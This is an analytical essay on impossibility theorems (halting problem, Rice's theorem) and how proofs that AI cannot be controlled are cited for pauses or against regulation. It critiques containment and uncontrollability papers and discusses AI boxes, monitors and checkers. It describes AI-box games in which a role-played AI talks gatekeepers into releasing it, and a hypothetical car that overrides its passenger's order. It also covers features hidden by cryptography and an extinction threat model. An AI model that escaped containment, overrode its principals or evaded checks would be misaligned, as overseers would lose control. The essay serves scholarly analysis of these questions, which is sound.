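# Citing proofs that AI cannot be controlled, for pausing AI and against regulating it

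## What an impossibility theorem says and what a policy argument adds to it

People draw two opposite demands from the claim that no algorithm can guarantee that an AI is safe. Some campaigners conclude that nobody should build advanced AI, since nobody could ever be sure it was safe. Some opponents of regulation conclude that governments should not mandate safety tests, audits or watermarks, since no such measure can do what the law requires of it.

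The claim that AI cannot be controlled has real mathematics behind it. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method of a stated kind can do a stated task under stated assumptions, and computer science has had such theorems since the 1930s. The two that matter most for arguments about AI are the undecidability of the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, and a generalisation that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Neither result is about AI in particular, and neither contains a recommendation. Anyone who uses them to argue for a ban or against a law has to add premises, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

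### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program and waiting can show that it finishes, but not that it runs forever, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day. Turing proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

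Suppose somebody has written a perfect halting checker. Anyone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker outputs "halts", and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". Either way the checker is wrong about this program, so a perfect halting checker cannot exist.

A perfect safety checker cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any given program halts, and Turing proved that no general method can do that. Suppose a program is "unsafe" if it ever performs one forbidden operation, such as deleting a customer database. Any program M can be placed in a wrapper that first simulates M with no outside effects, then deletes the database if and only if the simulation finishes. The wrapper is unsafe exactly when M halts, so checking the wrapper's safety would reveal whether M halts. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe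 program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses this construction and credits it to an earlier proof about containing a superintelligent AI.

Rice's theorem generalises the argument beyond databases: every non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem covers programs' behaviour and not their text; whether a program's code contains the word "delete" is easy to decide. The proof repeats the wrapper trick, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets it out in an appendix. Choose a program q that has the property, and suppose that a program which never produces any result lacks it (if it has the property, swap the roles). Then build a machine that simulates M and, once M finishes, behaves like q. This machine has the property exactly when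 M halts.

Several writers have restated this for language models. A blog post, *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), imagines an oracle that could tell whether a given language model will ever output a sentence advocating violence. The post then describes a contrived "language model" that simulates another program, printing a harmless sentence at each step and a violent one if the program halts. The oracle would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses the self-referential version, in which an adversarial model runs the alignment verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

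The theorem is that for *every* checker there is *some* program on which it fails. People who read too much into these proofs usually swap "every" and "some", and conclude that there is some program on which every checker fails. That is false, because a checker that always outputs "safe" and one that always outputs "unsafe" can't both be wrong about the same program.

Nobody may know whether a particular program is safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and performs the forbidden operation if it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found a counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. So even a program that is easy to read can be one that nobody can currently certify. But the obstacle here is an open problem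 in number theory, which somebody might solve. Turing's theorem is about methods that must work on all programs, so it doesn't settle whether any particular program can be certified.

For this reason Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary". They accept that no verifier works on an arbitrary AI model, and conclude that developers should build models from components and operations they have already proved to behave as intended. *The hard problem of hard alignment* similarly rejects perfect compliance as a false goal and describes work on reducing risk as "profoundly worthwhile".

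### A checker that may answer "don't know"

A small example shows how much room the theorem leaves. Suppose that programs are deterministic, take no input, and can delete the database only through a single delete instruction. A checker works through these steps:

1. If the code contains no delete instruction, output "safe".
2. Otherwise run the program for 1,000 steps in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the machine where its actions have no lasting effect. If it deletes the database there, output "unsafe".
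3. If it finishes within the 1,000 steps without deleting anything, output "safe".
4. If it is still running, output "don't know".

This checker always finishes and is never wrong. Although crude, it is useful, because many programs either lack the dangerous instruction or finish quickly. Its owner can reduce the number of "don't know" answers by raising the limit to a million steps or by adding a rule that recognises harmless loops.

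The theorem implies that an error-free checker that always finishes must output "don't know" for some programs. If it never did, it would be the perfect checker that cannot exist. One such program runs the checker on its own code and deletes the database only if the output is "safe". "Safe" would be wrong because the program would then delete the database, and "unsafe" would be wrong because the program would then do nothing. The checker therefore has to output "don't know", and the program is harmless.

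Pérez-Acle tested safety checks on toy programs. Among all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple machine language, error-free methods settled the safety of 98.2% and left 1.8% undecided. A second experiment used 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, only 1.6% of which were unsafe, and a cruder test that had to give a yes or no after a fixed number of steps. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a test of 32 steps wrongly passed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. A third experiment used programs that were each written to defeat a particular checker. Seven of the eight checkers took shortcuts instead of running the program for its whole time limit, and all seven were wrong at every limit about the program written to defeat them.

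These are random strings of toy instructions, so the percentages don't show how often a trained neural network would defeat a checker. The contrast between the two experiments is more informative, because hard cases were rare when nobody was looking for them and unavoidable when somebody was. Turing's and Rice's theorems are worst-case results. They establish that every method fails on some cases, which may differ from method to method, but they don't establish how common those cases are. For AI, a lot therefore depends on whether the code being examined comes from something that is, in effect, working against the examiner.

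Computer scientists call a safety checker *sound* if it never passes an unsafe program, and *complete* if it passes every safe one. Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, defines soundness more generally in Communications of the ACM as rejecting all violations, and completeness as accepting all desirable cases. If "don't know" counts as a refusal, the checker above is sound but incomplete. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for arbitrary programs.

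A checker can trivially be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Practical tools fall between these extremes, and Meyer observes that practice is less forgiving than the theory might suggest, because programmers soon abandon a tool whose real findings are hard to pick out among false alarms. Engineers therefore also track *precision*, the share of a tool's alarms that are real.

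People run sound-but-incomplete checkers at scale. Linux has one for eBPF programs, small extensions that users load into the core of the operating system. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier tracks the range of values that each register and each stack slot could hold. It admits the extensions that it can show to be safe and turns away the rest, including some harmless ones. (The verifier is itself software, so bugs in it could still let a bad program through.)

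This approach works even for halting. In 2011 Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, wrote about Terminator, a tool that proves that programs finish and that had found subtle errors in Microsoft's software. He argued that most real programs that finish do so for simple reasons, because programmers almost never think up deep ones, and he called on the field to get over its "unsolvability phobia". But his explanation is about code that people write. Nobody chose the billions of numbers inside a trained neural network for reasons that a colleague could follow, so extending Vardi's optimism to these networks requires a separate argument.

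The "don't know" answers are also spread unevenly. If the examiner has unlimited time, running each program will eventually catch every violation of a prohibition, but no method will clear every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that for two other kinds of rule, "the published output must not depend on a secret" and "every request must eventually get an answer", no method can confirm every violation, and none can confirm every case of compliance. The practical advice is to write rules, where possible, about something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts, because a finite record can show whether it did so but can't show that a program will never do something.

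### Four kinds of limit

Undecidability is only one of the things people mean when they call a check impossible. It holds however much time and memory the examiner has, and it depends on the idealised assumption that the programs being examined have no fixed limit on either.

Critics of the halting argument often point out, correctly, that real computers are finite, but this does little to help their case. A machine with m bits of memory has 2<sup>m</sup> possible configurations. A deterministic program that runs for more than 2<sup>m</sup> steps must have repeated one of them and will loop forever, so an examiner could in principle settle whether it halts by watching for 2<sup>m</sup> steps. For a million bits, far less memory than any phone has, 2<sup>m</sup> has about 300,000 digits, so the question is decidable but *computationally intractable*, meaning that a method exists but nobody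 could ever finish running it.

Pérez-Acle proves that no cleverer method can avoid the wait in the worst case. Any checker that is right about every such program needs on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps on some of them. Similarly, if only the first T steps count, an always-correct checker must take roughly T steps on some program, which is no better than running the program in a sandbox. Melo and colleagues make the corresponding point about neural networks. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation and always halts, so an examiner could try all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs of L bits, but nobody can do this for inputs of realistic size. If a developer puts the network in a loop, as developers do to build agents, it is no longer guaranteed to halt unless they cap the number of rounds.

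*Cryptographic* limits are different because somebody knows the answer, but an examiner with bounded computing power cannot find it. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, notes that modern cryptography depends on the assumed hardness of problems such as factoring large integers. A designer can use such an assumption to hide a feature inside a program, so that the holder of a secret key can trigger it but an examiner without the key would have to solve the hard problem to notice it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and if it isn't, a limit that depends on its hardness no longer holds. Such limits are harsher than undecidability in one respect. A worst-case theorem can hold even if hard cases are rare, whereas cryptographers want problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. But these limits apply only if somebody has hidden the feature, and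 an examiner with access to the key or to the process that produced the program, for example, faces a different problem.

The remaining limits are *statistical*. They come from having too little data, and no amount of computing power removes them. Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 prompts at random from those that users will send to a model, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were one in a thousand, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the rate is lower. To support a bound of one in a million, the evaluator needs about three million prompts without a failure. Even then, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could produce up to a thousand failures a day. The calculation also no longer holds if users start sending prompts unlike those in the sample. The limit is absolute when two sources produce each text with the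 same probability, because nobody can then tell from a text which source it came from.

These limits have different remedies. Better hardware or a cleverer algorithm may help with a problem that is slow to solve in practice, more samples help with a statistical bound, and access to secrets helps against cryptographic hiding. The remedy for undecidability is to change the question, either by accepting some "don't know" answers or by restricting which programs people may submit.

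### From the theorem to the policy

An argument that starts from one of these results and ends in a policy needs four steps, whether or not the person making it spells them out:

1. **Theorem.** No method of a certain kind can do a certain task, under certain assumptions.
2. **Linking premise.** Real AI systems, and the real safeguards in dispute, resemble the objects in the theorem closely enough for the result to matter.
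3. **Value premise.** The risk that remains is acceptable, or it is not.
4. **Policy conclusion.** So governments should ban the technology, pause it, or drop a proposed rule.

An argument against building advanced AI might start from the theorem that no algorithm can correctly judge the safety of every program. It would then add two premises: only such an algorithm could establish that an advanced AI is safe, and nobody should run a possibly catastrophic system without establishing that it is safe. It would conclude that nobody should build one. The same theorem supports the demand not to regulate when it is combined with two different premises.

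A reader should ask which methods the theorem covers and which of the four limits it concerns. Sometimes there is no theorem, and people say "impossible" as an informal judgement or because a safeguard failed in most of the experiments they have seen. Evidence of frequent failure can be a better basis for policy than a theorem because it is about real systems, but it does not establish that a safeguard can never work.

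The argument depends mostly on the linking premise, which usually gets the least attention. Pérez-Acle offers three questions for testing it: whether the agent can write programs in a fully general programming language and run them without a time limit, whether the rule concerns what the code visibly does rather than how its text looks, and whether every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check. The undecidability theorems apply only if all three answers are yes. Melo and colleagues in effect add a question about what the developer is free to change. A developer can take any model that is certain to halt, run a judging program on each output, and substitute a harmless default whenever the judge rejects one. The combined system never emits an output that the judge rejects, and no theorem rules this out.

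However, somebody has to write the judge. The forbidden operation in the proofs is one precisely specified event, and Pérez-Acle concedes that it is not a model of harm. Dougherty makes a related point about reductions, the technique of turning one problem into another that the halting argument relies on. Companies that sell automated hiring, for instance, treat hiring as if it reduced to a classification problem, but the mathematics doesn't establish whether the translation keeps what matters about hiring. The same question arises when somebody translates "this AI will not hurt people" into "this program never performs operation X". A theorem about X may fail to carry over to harm, but that would not be evidence that anyone can verify the absence of harm, which is vaguer than X and may well be harder to check.

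Dougherty also recommends a more modest use of Rice's theorem, to test advertising. On this view, vendors who claim total guarantees for automated content moderation, code review or the checking of "aligned" behaviour are making false claims. This is true of any tool whose maker says it works on every program, but not of all guarantees, because a guarantee that covers only programs in some restricted form can be total.

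No theorem supplies the value premise. In the editorial on Terminator, Vardi wrote that engineering provides confidence, not mathematical guarantees. Whether confidence is enough depends on the consequences if it is misplaced, and someone who fears human extinction will reasonably set the bar higher than someone who worries about a rude chatbot. The choice of what to count as a violation is also, as Meyer says of program analysis, "human and subjective". So is the choice between a stricter check, which blocks more harmless systems, and a looser one, which lets through more dangerous ones.

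A quick way to test the policy conclusion is to replace AI with other software. Rice's theorem applies to autopilots and spreadsheets as well as to language models. If the argument for a ban is only the theorem plus a demand for certainty, it would also justify grounding every aircraft with an autopilot. The argument that regulation is pointless because checks are imperfect would likewise justify abolishing autopilot certification. Anyone who wants neither result has to add a claim specific to AI in the second or third step, and that claim needs its own evidence.

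## The proofs said to show that advanced AI cannot be controlled

People who say that AI has been proved uncontrollable are usually citing one of two works. The twelve-page paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) derives a theorem from the halting problem. The theorem is correct but covers less than the paper's title suggests. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combines several short arguments of his own with a long survey of limits from other fields. It covers a much wider range of material but proves a much smaller share of its claims.

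### The containment theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Proposals for controlling such a system often start with a "box", an environment that restricts what the machine can sense and do. The paper makes two assumptions that favor control. Experts have a perfect box, in which they can test the machine without danger, and a precise definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues ask if the experts could then always judge correctly whether to let the machine act.

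In the formal model, the machine runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the result. A function Harm(R, D) must always finish and return "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" if it would not. A function Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

The proof that no such Harm function exists uses the database wrapper from the previous section with a different final operation. Alfonseca and colleagues write a program, HaltHarm, that runs any program T on any input I and, if T halts, calls HarmHumans(), which harms humans in a finite time. T has no connection to the outside world, so running it harms nobody, and HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I. A working Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem.

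This proof does not depend on the machine being intelligent. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues separately assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program it receives as data), that the inputs D include everything a universal machine could receive, and that R's programming language contains at least one HarmHumans() operation. They defend this by arguing that a superintelligence and the world it acts in are arbitrarily complex. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

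If a superintelligence carries out whatever its input describes, checking it on every input is as hard as checking every program. Without this assumption, a critic could reply that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while the controllers need to check only their own superintelligence, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

However, the argument requires more than the ability to simulate any program. An interpreter could run any program it receives inside sealed memory, with a green light when the program finishes as its only output. It would be universal, yet its owner could be sure that it would never delete a database, even if the language it runs has a delete command. The conclusion follows only if R actually carries out the harmful operation whenever the program it is simulating reaches that operation. This is a premise about the machine's design, and nobody has proved it for superintelligence.

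Under the theorem's definition, a machine is containable only if some strategy stops it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A box that stays shut forever prevents all the harm that the model covers, but it doesn't meet this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. In the terms of the previous section, the theorem rules out a check that is both sound and complete. It does not show that a machine can escape from a box, or that a cautious checker would let a harmful one out. The central section of the 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, is headed "Containment is incomputable". The 2021 version has the more accurate heading "Total Containment Is Incomputable", but the paper's title still lacks the word "total".

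Alfonseca and colleagues also write that any solution to the harm question must simulate the program in isolation, because finding the answer must not itself hurt anyone. The proof doesn't use this claim, and the claim isn't true in general, since the small checker in the previous section clears some programs without running them.

Alfonseca and colleagues attach substantial caveats to their result. They accept that approximate methods exist for problems of this kind, and that in the best case controllers could make the error rate as small as they like, but never zero. They also observe that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee, and that no smartphone app has yet started a nuclear war. Most readers want to know whether the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues write that this is not obvious, and that computability theory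 cannot answer the question.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, said in a Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, that the containment algorithm might run without reaching a verdict, and its users would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI. He said this makes the algorithm "unusable". But the users could set a deadline and keep the machine in its box if the algorithm has not cleared it by then. They would then lose the benefit of harmless machines that take too long to check. For very complex systems this could be every machine, which would make the box safe but useless. The paper itself discusses this trade-off.

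### Arbitrary programs and designed ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a reply within weeks. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Jaime Sevilla and John Burden argue that engineers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have verified much more complicated software, including an operating system. Developers could also avoid the assumption about universality by building an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, but people choose what to compute for reasons, and hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle.

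Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence would not be restricted in this way, because its makers would write it in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation), give it powerful sensors and use the state of the world as its input. They think the machine would need all of this to help with epidemics or climate change.

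The point about the language is weak, because engineers also verify programs written in Turing-complete languages. Only the program's own behavior matters, whatever else its language allows. The point about the world is stronger. In the proof, harm is an explicit call to HarmHumans(), but a real system would do harm through ordinary outputs, such as an email or a purchase order, whose effects depend on what other people and machines do next. An operating system can be verified against a specification, but nobody has written one for "does not hurt anyone". CSER concede the related point that an AI system can be predictable in principle and still have unintended consequences that nobody foresees, which they call a great potential source of risk.

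Yampolskiy agrees with the critics about what the theorem covers. He writes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved containment unsolvable "but only for arbitrary programs", and the preprint of his paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), already has the same qualification. But he doesn't find it very reassuring. He quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, as saying that humans would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space, but that they get to design the one they build. Yampolskiy answers that this is right in theory and unlikely in practice. A leading machine-learning conference may attract more than 10,000 people and its safety workshop up to 100, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers build the first general AI at about 1%. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the chance rises to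 at most 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of "an arbitrary AI".

Workshop attendance is weak evidence of who will build what, but the larger problem is that the argument uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from the theorem. In the theorem, it means that the checker must be right about every program, including those written to defeat it. A careless company's model is more likely to be unsafe, but it is still one particular program, and the company's carelessness doesn't make the model's safety undecidable. Examiners can study how the company trained it, limit how long it runs and put filters around it.

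Yampolskiy could have made a better reply with the passage he quotes, in which Russell also warns against methods that guarantee nobody will understand how the resulting system works. Developers train neural networks without choosing their internal workings, so a trained network may be more like the machine from outer space than like a verified operating system. But this argument depends on how little people now understand about these networks, and better tools for inspecting them would weaken it.

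As the previous section explained, the fact that real machines are finite does little to help the critics, because exhaustive checks take too long. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. An n-state busy beaver is the Turing machine with n states that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for all n. Each n has a definite answer, but the work needed to find it grows without limit. When the paper came out, the best known five-state machine wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines still had to be ruled out to prove it was the champion. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed that proof in 2024. The six-state record was already more than 10<sup>18267</sup> symbols in 2021.

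So even when patient work settles a hard case, the next size up may still be hopeless. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence is harder to judge than a busy beaver, because it has so many more states. This is an intuition, not a theorem, since size alone doesn't make a program hard to judge.

Fox (2024) makes a different objection to the argument in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem covers only what programs compute, not how they compute it. Fox defines a contained machine as one that leaks no dangerous information, either in its output or while it is running. Two machines can then give identical outputs although only one is contained, because the other writes a secret into its memory and erases it before finishing. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to containment, and Fox concludes that the decidability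 of containment remains open.

This is less damaging than it first appears. The proof about Harm(R, D) is a direct reduction from the halting problem and doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. The same reduction works for Fox's definition if someone can write a program that runs T without leaking anything and then leaks a secret if T halts. Fox expects containment to turn out undecidable, and cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, played an AI in a box. He talked the human gatekeeper into releasing him in three games out of five. These games are evidence that human gatekeepers often fail, but they have no bearing on whether an algorithm can decide containment.

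Fox does show that a superintelligent overseer would be subject to the same theorem as a human one if, as most physicists and computer scientists believe, the laws of physics allow no machine to compute more than a Turing machine can. Such an overseer might check many more cases, and faster, but it could not be right about all of them.

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and readily grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. He then distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

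- Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has judged that a workout would do them good.

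His thesis is that none of these provides both safety and control with 100% certainty.

Yampolskiy offers a proof against explicit control, modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). In it, an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow an order. Yampolskiy writes that the AI is uncontrolled either way.

The logic is valid, and it proves that no agent can obey every order if self-contradictory orders count. But this is also true of soldiers and calculators, and it has no bearing on whether a machine can obey "stop" or "shut down". A designer can have the machine reject self-contradictory orders, as programming languages reject malformed commands, and answering "Disobey!" with an error message harms nobody. Yampolskiy compares "Disobey!" to the unprovable statements in Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The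 analogy doesn't help his case much, because Gödel's theorem left the ordinary theorems of arithmetic as secure as before.

A defender could fairly say that Yampolskiy is attacking only *complete* control, and that the paradox does show complete obedience to be incoherent. But then losing complete control is nothing to fear. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses the same paradox to conclude that the very structure of explicit control is flawed, which doesn't follow from the existence of one order that nobody needs to give. The example of the car on the highway is a much better argument against explicit control, because it shows without any paradox that literal obedience can be dangerous.

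The case against delegated control is philosophical. Yampolskiy argues against Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. He calls present humanity H<sub>0</sub> and the improved version H<sub>10000000</sub>, and argues that an AI that serves the second group is not under the control of the first. The improved humans might even come to believe that nobody should have children. He derives nothing from the mathematical notation. The argument also relies on the claim that an adviser who shared our values would be of little use to us. But doctors share their patients' goal of recovery, and are useful because they know more about how to achieve it.

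Yampolskiy gives implicit and aligned control only a few sentences, describing them as compromises between the two extremes that guarantee neither safety nor control. A sensible developer would try for these kinds of control, so a proof would be most valuable here, but he doesn't give one. A commenter on von Wendt and Ellen's summary of the paper made this criticism, and added that the arguments concern the meanings of words more than the substance.

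The definitions account for much of the result. Yampolskiy counts an AI as unsafe if it carries out a malicious order, and as uncontrolled if it refuses one. By this standard, no tool that a malicious person can use is both safe and under control, however unintelligent it is. Who gives the orders is a serious political question, but it would remain even if engineers had perfect technical control.

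### Prediction, explanation and verification

Other arguments start from what humans cannot know about a superintelligence. In his proof that it is unpredictable, Yampolskiy argues that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

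The argument has a gap, since someone could predict a deterministic program by running a copy of it on another computer, without becoming any smarter. More importantly, control does not require predicting every decision. A chess player who can't foresee a strong program's next move can still predict that it will make a legal one and will probably win. Yampolskiy claims only that specific actions can't be predicted precisely and consistently, and he allows that statistical predictions may do better than chance. So his result does not rule out knowing that a system will stay within certain limits.

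One point in his favour is that a superintelligence might get around limits its designers thought secure. A chess program can't move outside the board, but an AI that acts in the world has no such clear boundary. To be confident in the limits, designers therefore need a safeguard that holds whatever the system decides, such as a physical restriction. Whether anyone can build such a safeguard is an open engineering question, which a proof about the definition of "smarter" cannot settle.

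Yampolskiy's argument from explainability has a similar form. He claims that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation will be both fully accurate and comprehensible to humans. His reason is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have far more, so a human cannot fully understand them. But engineers understand laptops without tracking all the states of their memory, by using simplified descriptions that are accurate about the things they care about. The counting argument does not settle whether such descriptions exist for a superintelligence.

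On verification, Yampolskiy argues that even if somebody built a safe system, nobody could prove with certainty that it was safe, because the proof and the software that checks it may contain errors, which is true of every proof, including his own. He also quotes other researchers on more practical problems. Nobody has a complete physical model that links an AI's actions to their results, and every new version of the code would have to be proved safe again. These are good reasons to expect verification to be hard, and they don't depend on any impossibility theorem.

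Some of his other claims are analogies or generalisations from experience. He suggests that capability and control form a "conjugate pair", like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, so that more of one means less of the other. In physics the trade-off is a derived inequality between two measurable quantities, but Yampolskiy provides neither a measure of control nor a derivation. He also lists past failures of AI systems and infers that every security system will eventually fail, adding that if one has not failed yet, people should "just wait longer". The past failures are evidence that safeguards are unreliable, but no period without a failure, however long, could refute a claim that every system will eventually fail.

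### Limits from other fields

Linda Linsefors, another reader of the summary by von Wendt and Ellen, thought that the summary dwelt on some of the paper's weakest parts and gave too little credit to its survey of impossibility results from other disciplines. The survey does contain real theorems. Yampolskiy reasons that if solving the control problem requires solving another problem that is unsolvable, then the control problem is unsolvable too. This form of argument is valid, and Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem in this way. But in each case someone has to show that control requires solving the other problem.

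| Field | Result that Yampolskiy cites | Premise that would connect it to AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Control theory | A regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates | Keeping a superintelligence from specified harms requires a model of all of it |
| Social choice | No satisfactory voting method turns individuals' rankings into one ranking for society | An AI is under control only if it follows a single ranking that does justice to everyone |
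| Fairness | Unless groups have equal base rates, an imperfect classifier cannot equalise both kinds of error and the meaning of a positive result | A controlled AI must satisfy all of these standards at once |
| Economics | In some strategic situations, perfectly rational agents cannot learn to predict one another from observed actions alone | Overseers can only watch the AI's actions and cannot inspect its workings |
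| Physics | No device can control itself, and no two distinguishable devices can control each other | Humans and the AI would have to control each other |

Yampolskiy defends the premise about control theory by arguing that people cannot model a superintelligence. He mostly just quotes the other results and leaves the reader to make the connection, and he admits that quoting this way forces him to cherry-pick. Some of the premises look false. The result from physics, as he quotes it, rules out mutual control, but people want to control the machine without it controlling them. The theorem on voting has been known for decades, yet countries still hold elections and remove governments.

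Many such theorems, each lacking a connecting premise, do not add up to one proof. They may add up to a reason for pessimism, because they show how often reasonable-sounding requirements conflict. Yampolskiy sometimes describes the survey in roughly this way, as theoretical evidence to set beside expert judgement and the record of failures. On that reading, the case for uncontrollability is inductive, and a reader should weigh it like other evidence.

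### No proof of control, and no proof against it

Yampolskiy claims both that nobody has proved that humans can control advanced AI and that somebody has proved that they cannot. These are very different claims, and he sometimes makes them within a page of each other.

In the introduction he makes the weaker claim, that to his knowledge nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. In the next section he writes that "we currently do not know the status of the AI control problem" with any confidence, and in the discussion near the end he places the burden of proof on those who think it solvable. But he also promises in the introduction to show that the problem is *not* solvable, and he states in the conclusion that nobody will ever find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible". A few paragraphs later he writes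 more cautiously that it "appears" advanced systems can never be fully controllable, that the results are "limited", and that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

Yampolskiy's evidence supports the weaker claim much better. He reviewed a large literature and found that optimists gave opinions, probabilities and research plans, but no proof that AI can be controlled. The lack of such a proof does not show that control is impossible, just as the lack of a proof of Goldbach's conjecture does not refute it. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes on this, distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the admission "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof but, for the kinds of control that matter most, offers only that admission.

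Yampolskiy also says that the only way to definitively disprove his findings is to prove mathematically that AI safety is possible. That would be true if he had established his conclusion, but critics can reject an argument by pointing to a step that doesn't follow, without proving the opposite. His demand that developers carry the burden of proof is more reasonable when he presents it as a rule for making decisions. Someone who proposes to build a machine that could kill everyone should arguably have to show that it won't. But that is a judgement about acceptable risk, and it would be just as strong without an impossibility theorem.

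Haider shows how much the conclusion depends on the standard of control. She accepts the containment theorem and Yampolskiy's arguments, and defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. Hardly anything is under complete control in this sense. She recommends giving up on complete control and putting the resources into monitoring, human oversight and other ways of managing risk.

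### The argument from natural selection

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen defend a stronger conclusion than Yampolskiy's. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could not be fully controlled and, given enough time, would be certain to cause human extinction. They use "AGI" to mean machinery that learns and can maintain and replace all its own parts without people.

Landry and Ellen say that controlling such machinery requires repeatedly sensing the surroundings, modelling them, simulating what will happen, comparing the forecast with a goal and correcting the difference. Each step misses some effects, and the errors accumulate. Meanwhile the machinery keeps changing, and parts whose side effects happen to help produce more of them become more common, much as genes do. Hardware and people need different conditions. Melting silicon for chips, for example, takes more than 1,400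 °C. They conclude that the environment would shift towards what the machines need until humans could no longer live in it.

This is an argument by analogy with evolution, supported by general limits on measurement and computation. Its crucial premise is that no control system, including one run by the AGI itself, could correct the harmful changes as fast as they build up. Control is always incomplete, but that doesn't establish the premise, because incomplete control may still be sufficient. Landry and Ellen recognise that the question is whether the available control exceeds the required control, but they don't measure either.

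Extinction also need not be certain in the long run if the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total risk over all future time would stay below 2%. Landry and Ellen therefore need to show that the yearly risk cannot shrink in this way. They can reply that selection never stops as long as the parts vary. But they also stress that standardised hardware lets machines copy and run code identically in different places, and exact copying removes some of the variation that selection needs. An AGI that keeps learning would produce new variation, so the outcome depends on how much of it the system's error correction could catch, which no theorem establishes.

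## How campaigners use these proofs to call for a pause or a ban

Few campaigns against superintelligence cite a theorem. Writers who do mostly cite Yampolskiy's 2022 paper, and the most prominent of them is Yampolskiy himself. The campaigns with the most political support argue instead from expert warnings, recent incidents and the lack of any known way to control such a system. The lack of a known method supports a halt only until somebody finds one, while a proof that control is impossible would support a ban with no end date.

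### Who cites a proof, and what they ask for

Yampolskiy concludes in the paper that the control problem is unsolvable, and that anything less than 100% safety is not enough when human existence is at stake. He asks for much less than the permanent ban that would seem to follow. In the closing passage, which the journalist Claire Berlinski reprinted with her 2023 interview of him, he recommends considering "limited moratoriums and even partial bans" on certain types of AI. He also wants more effort and funding for safety research. He writes that his results should not make safety researchers give up, just as mathematicians did not give up after Gödel's incompleteness results.

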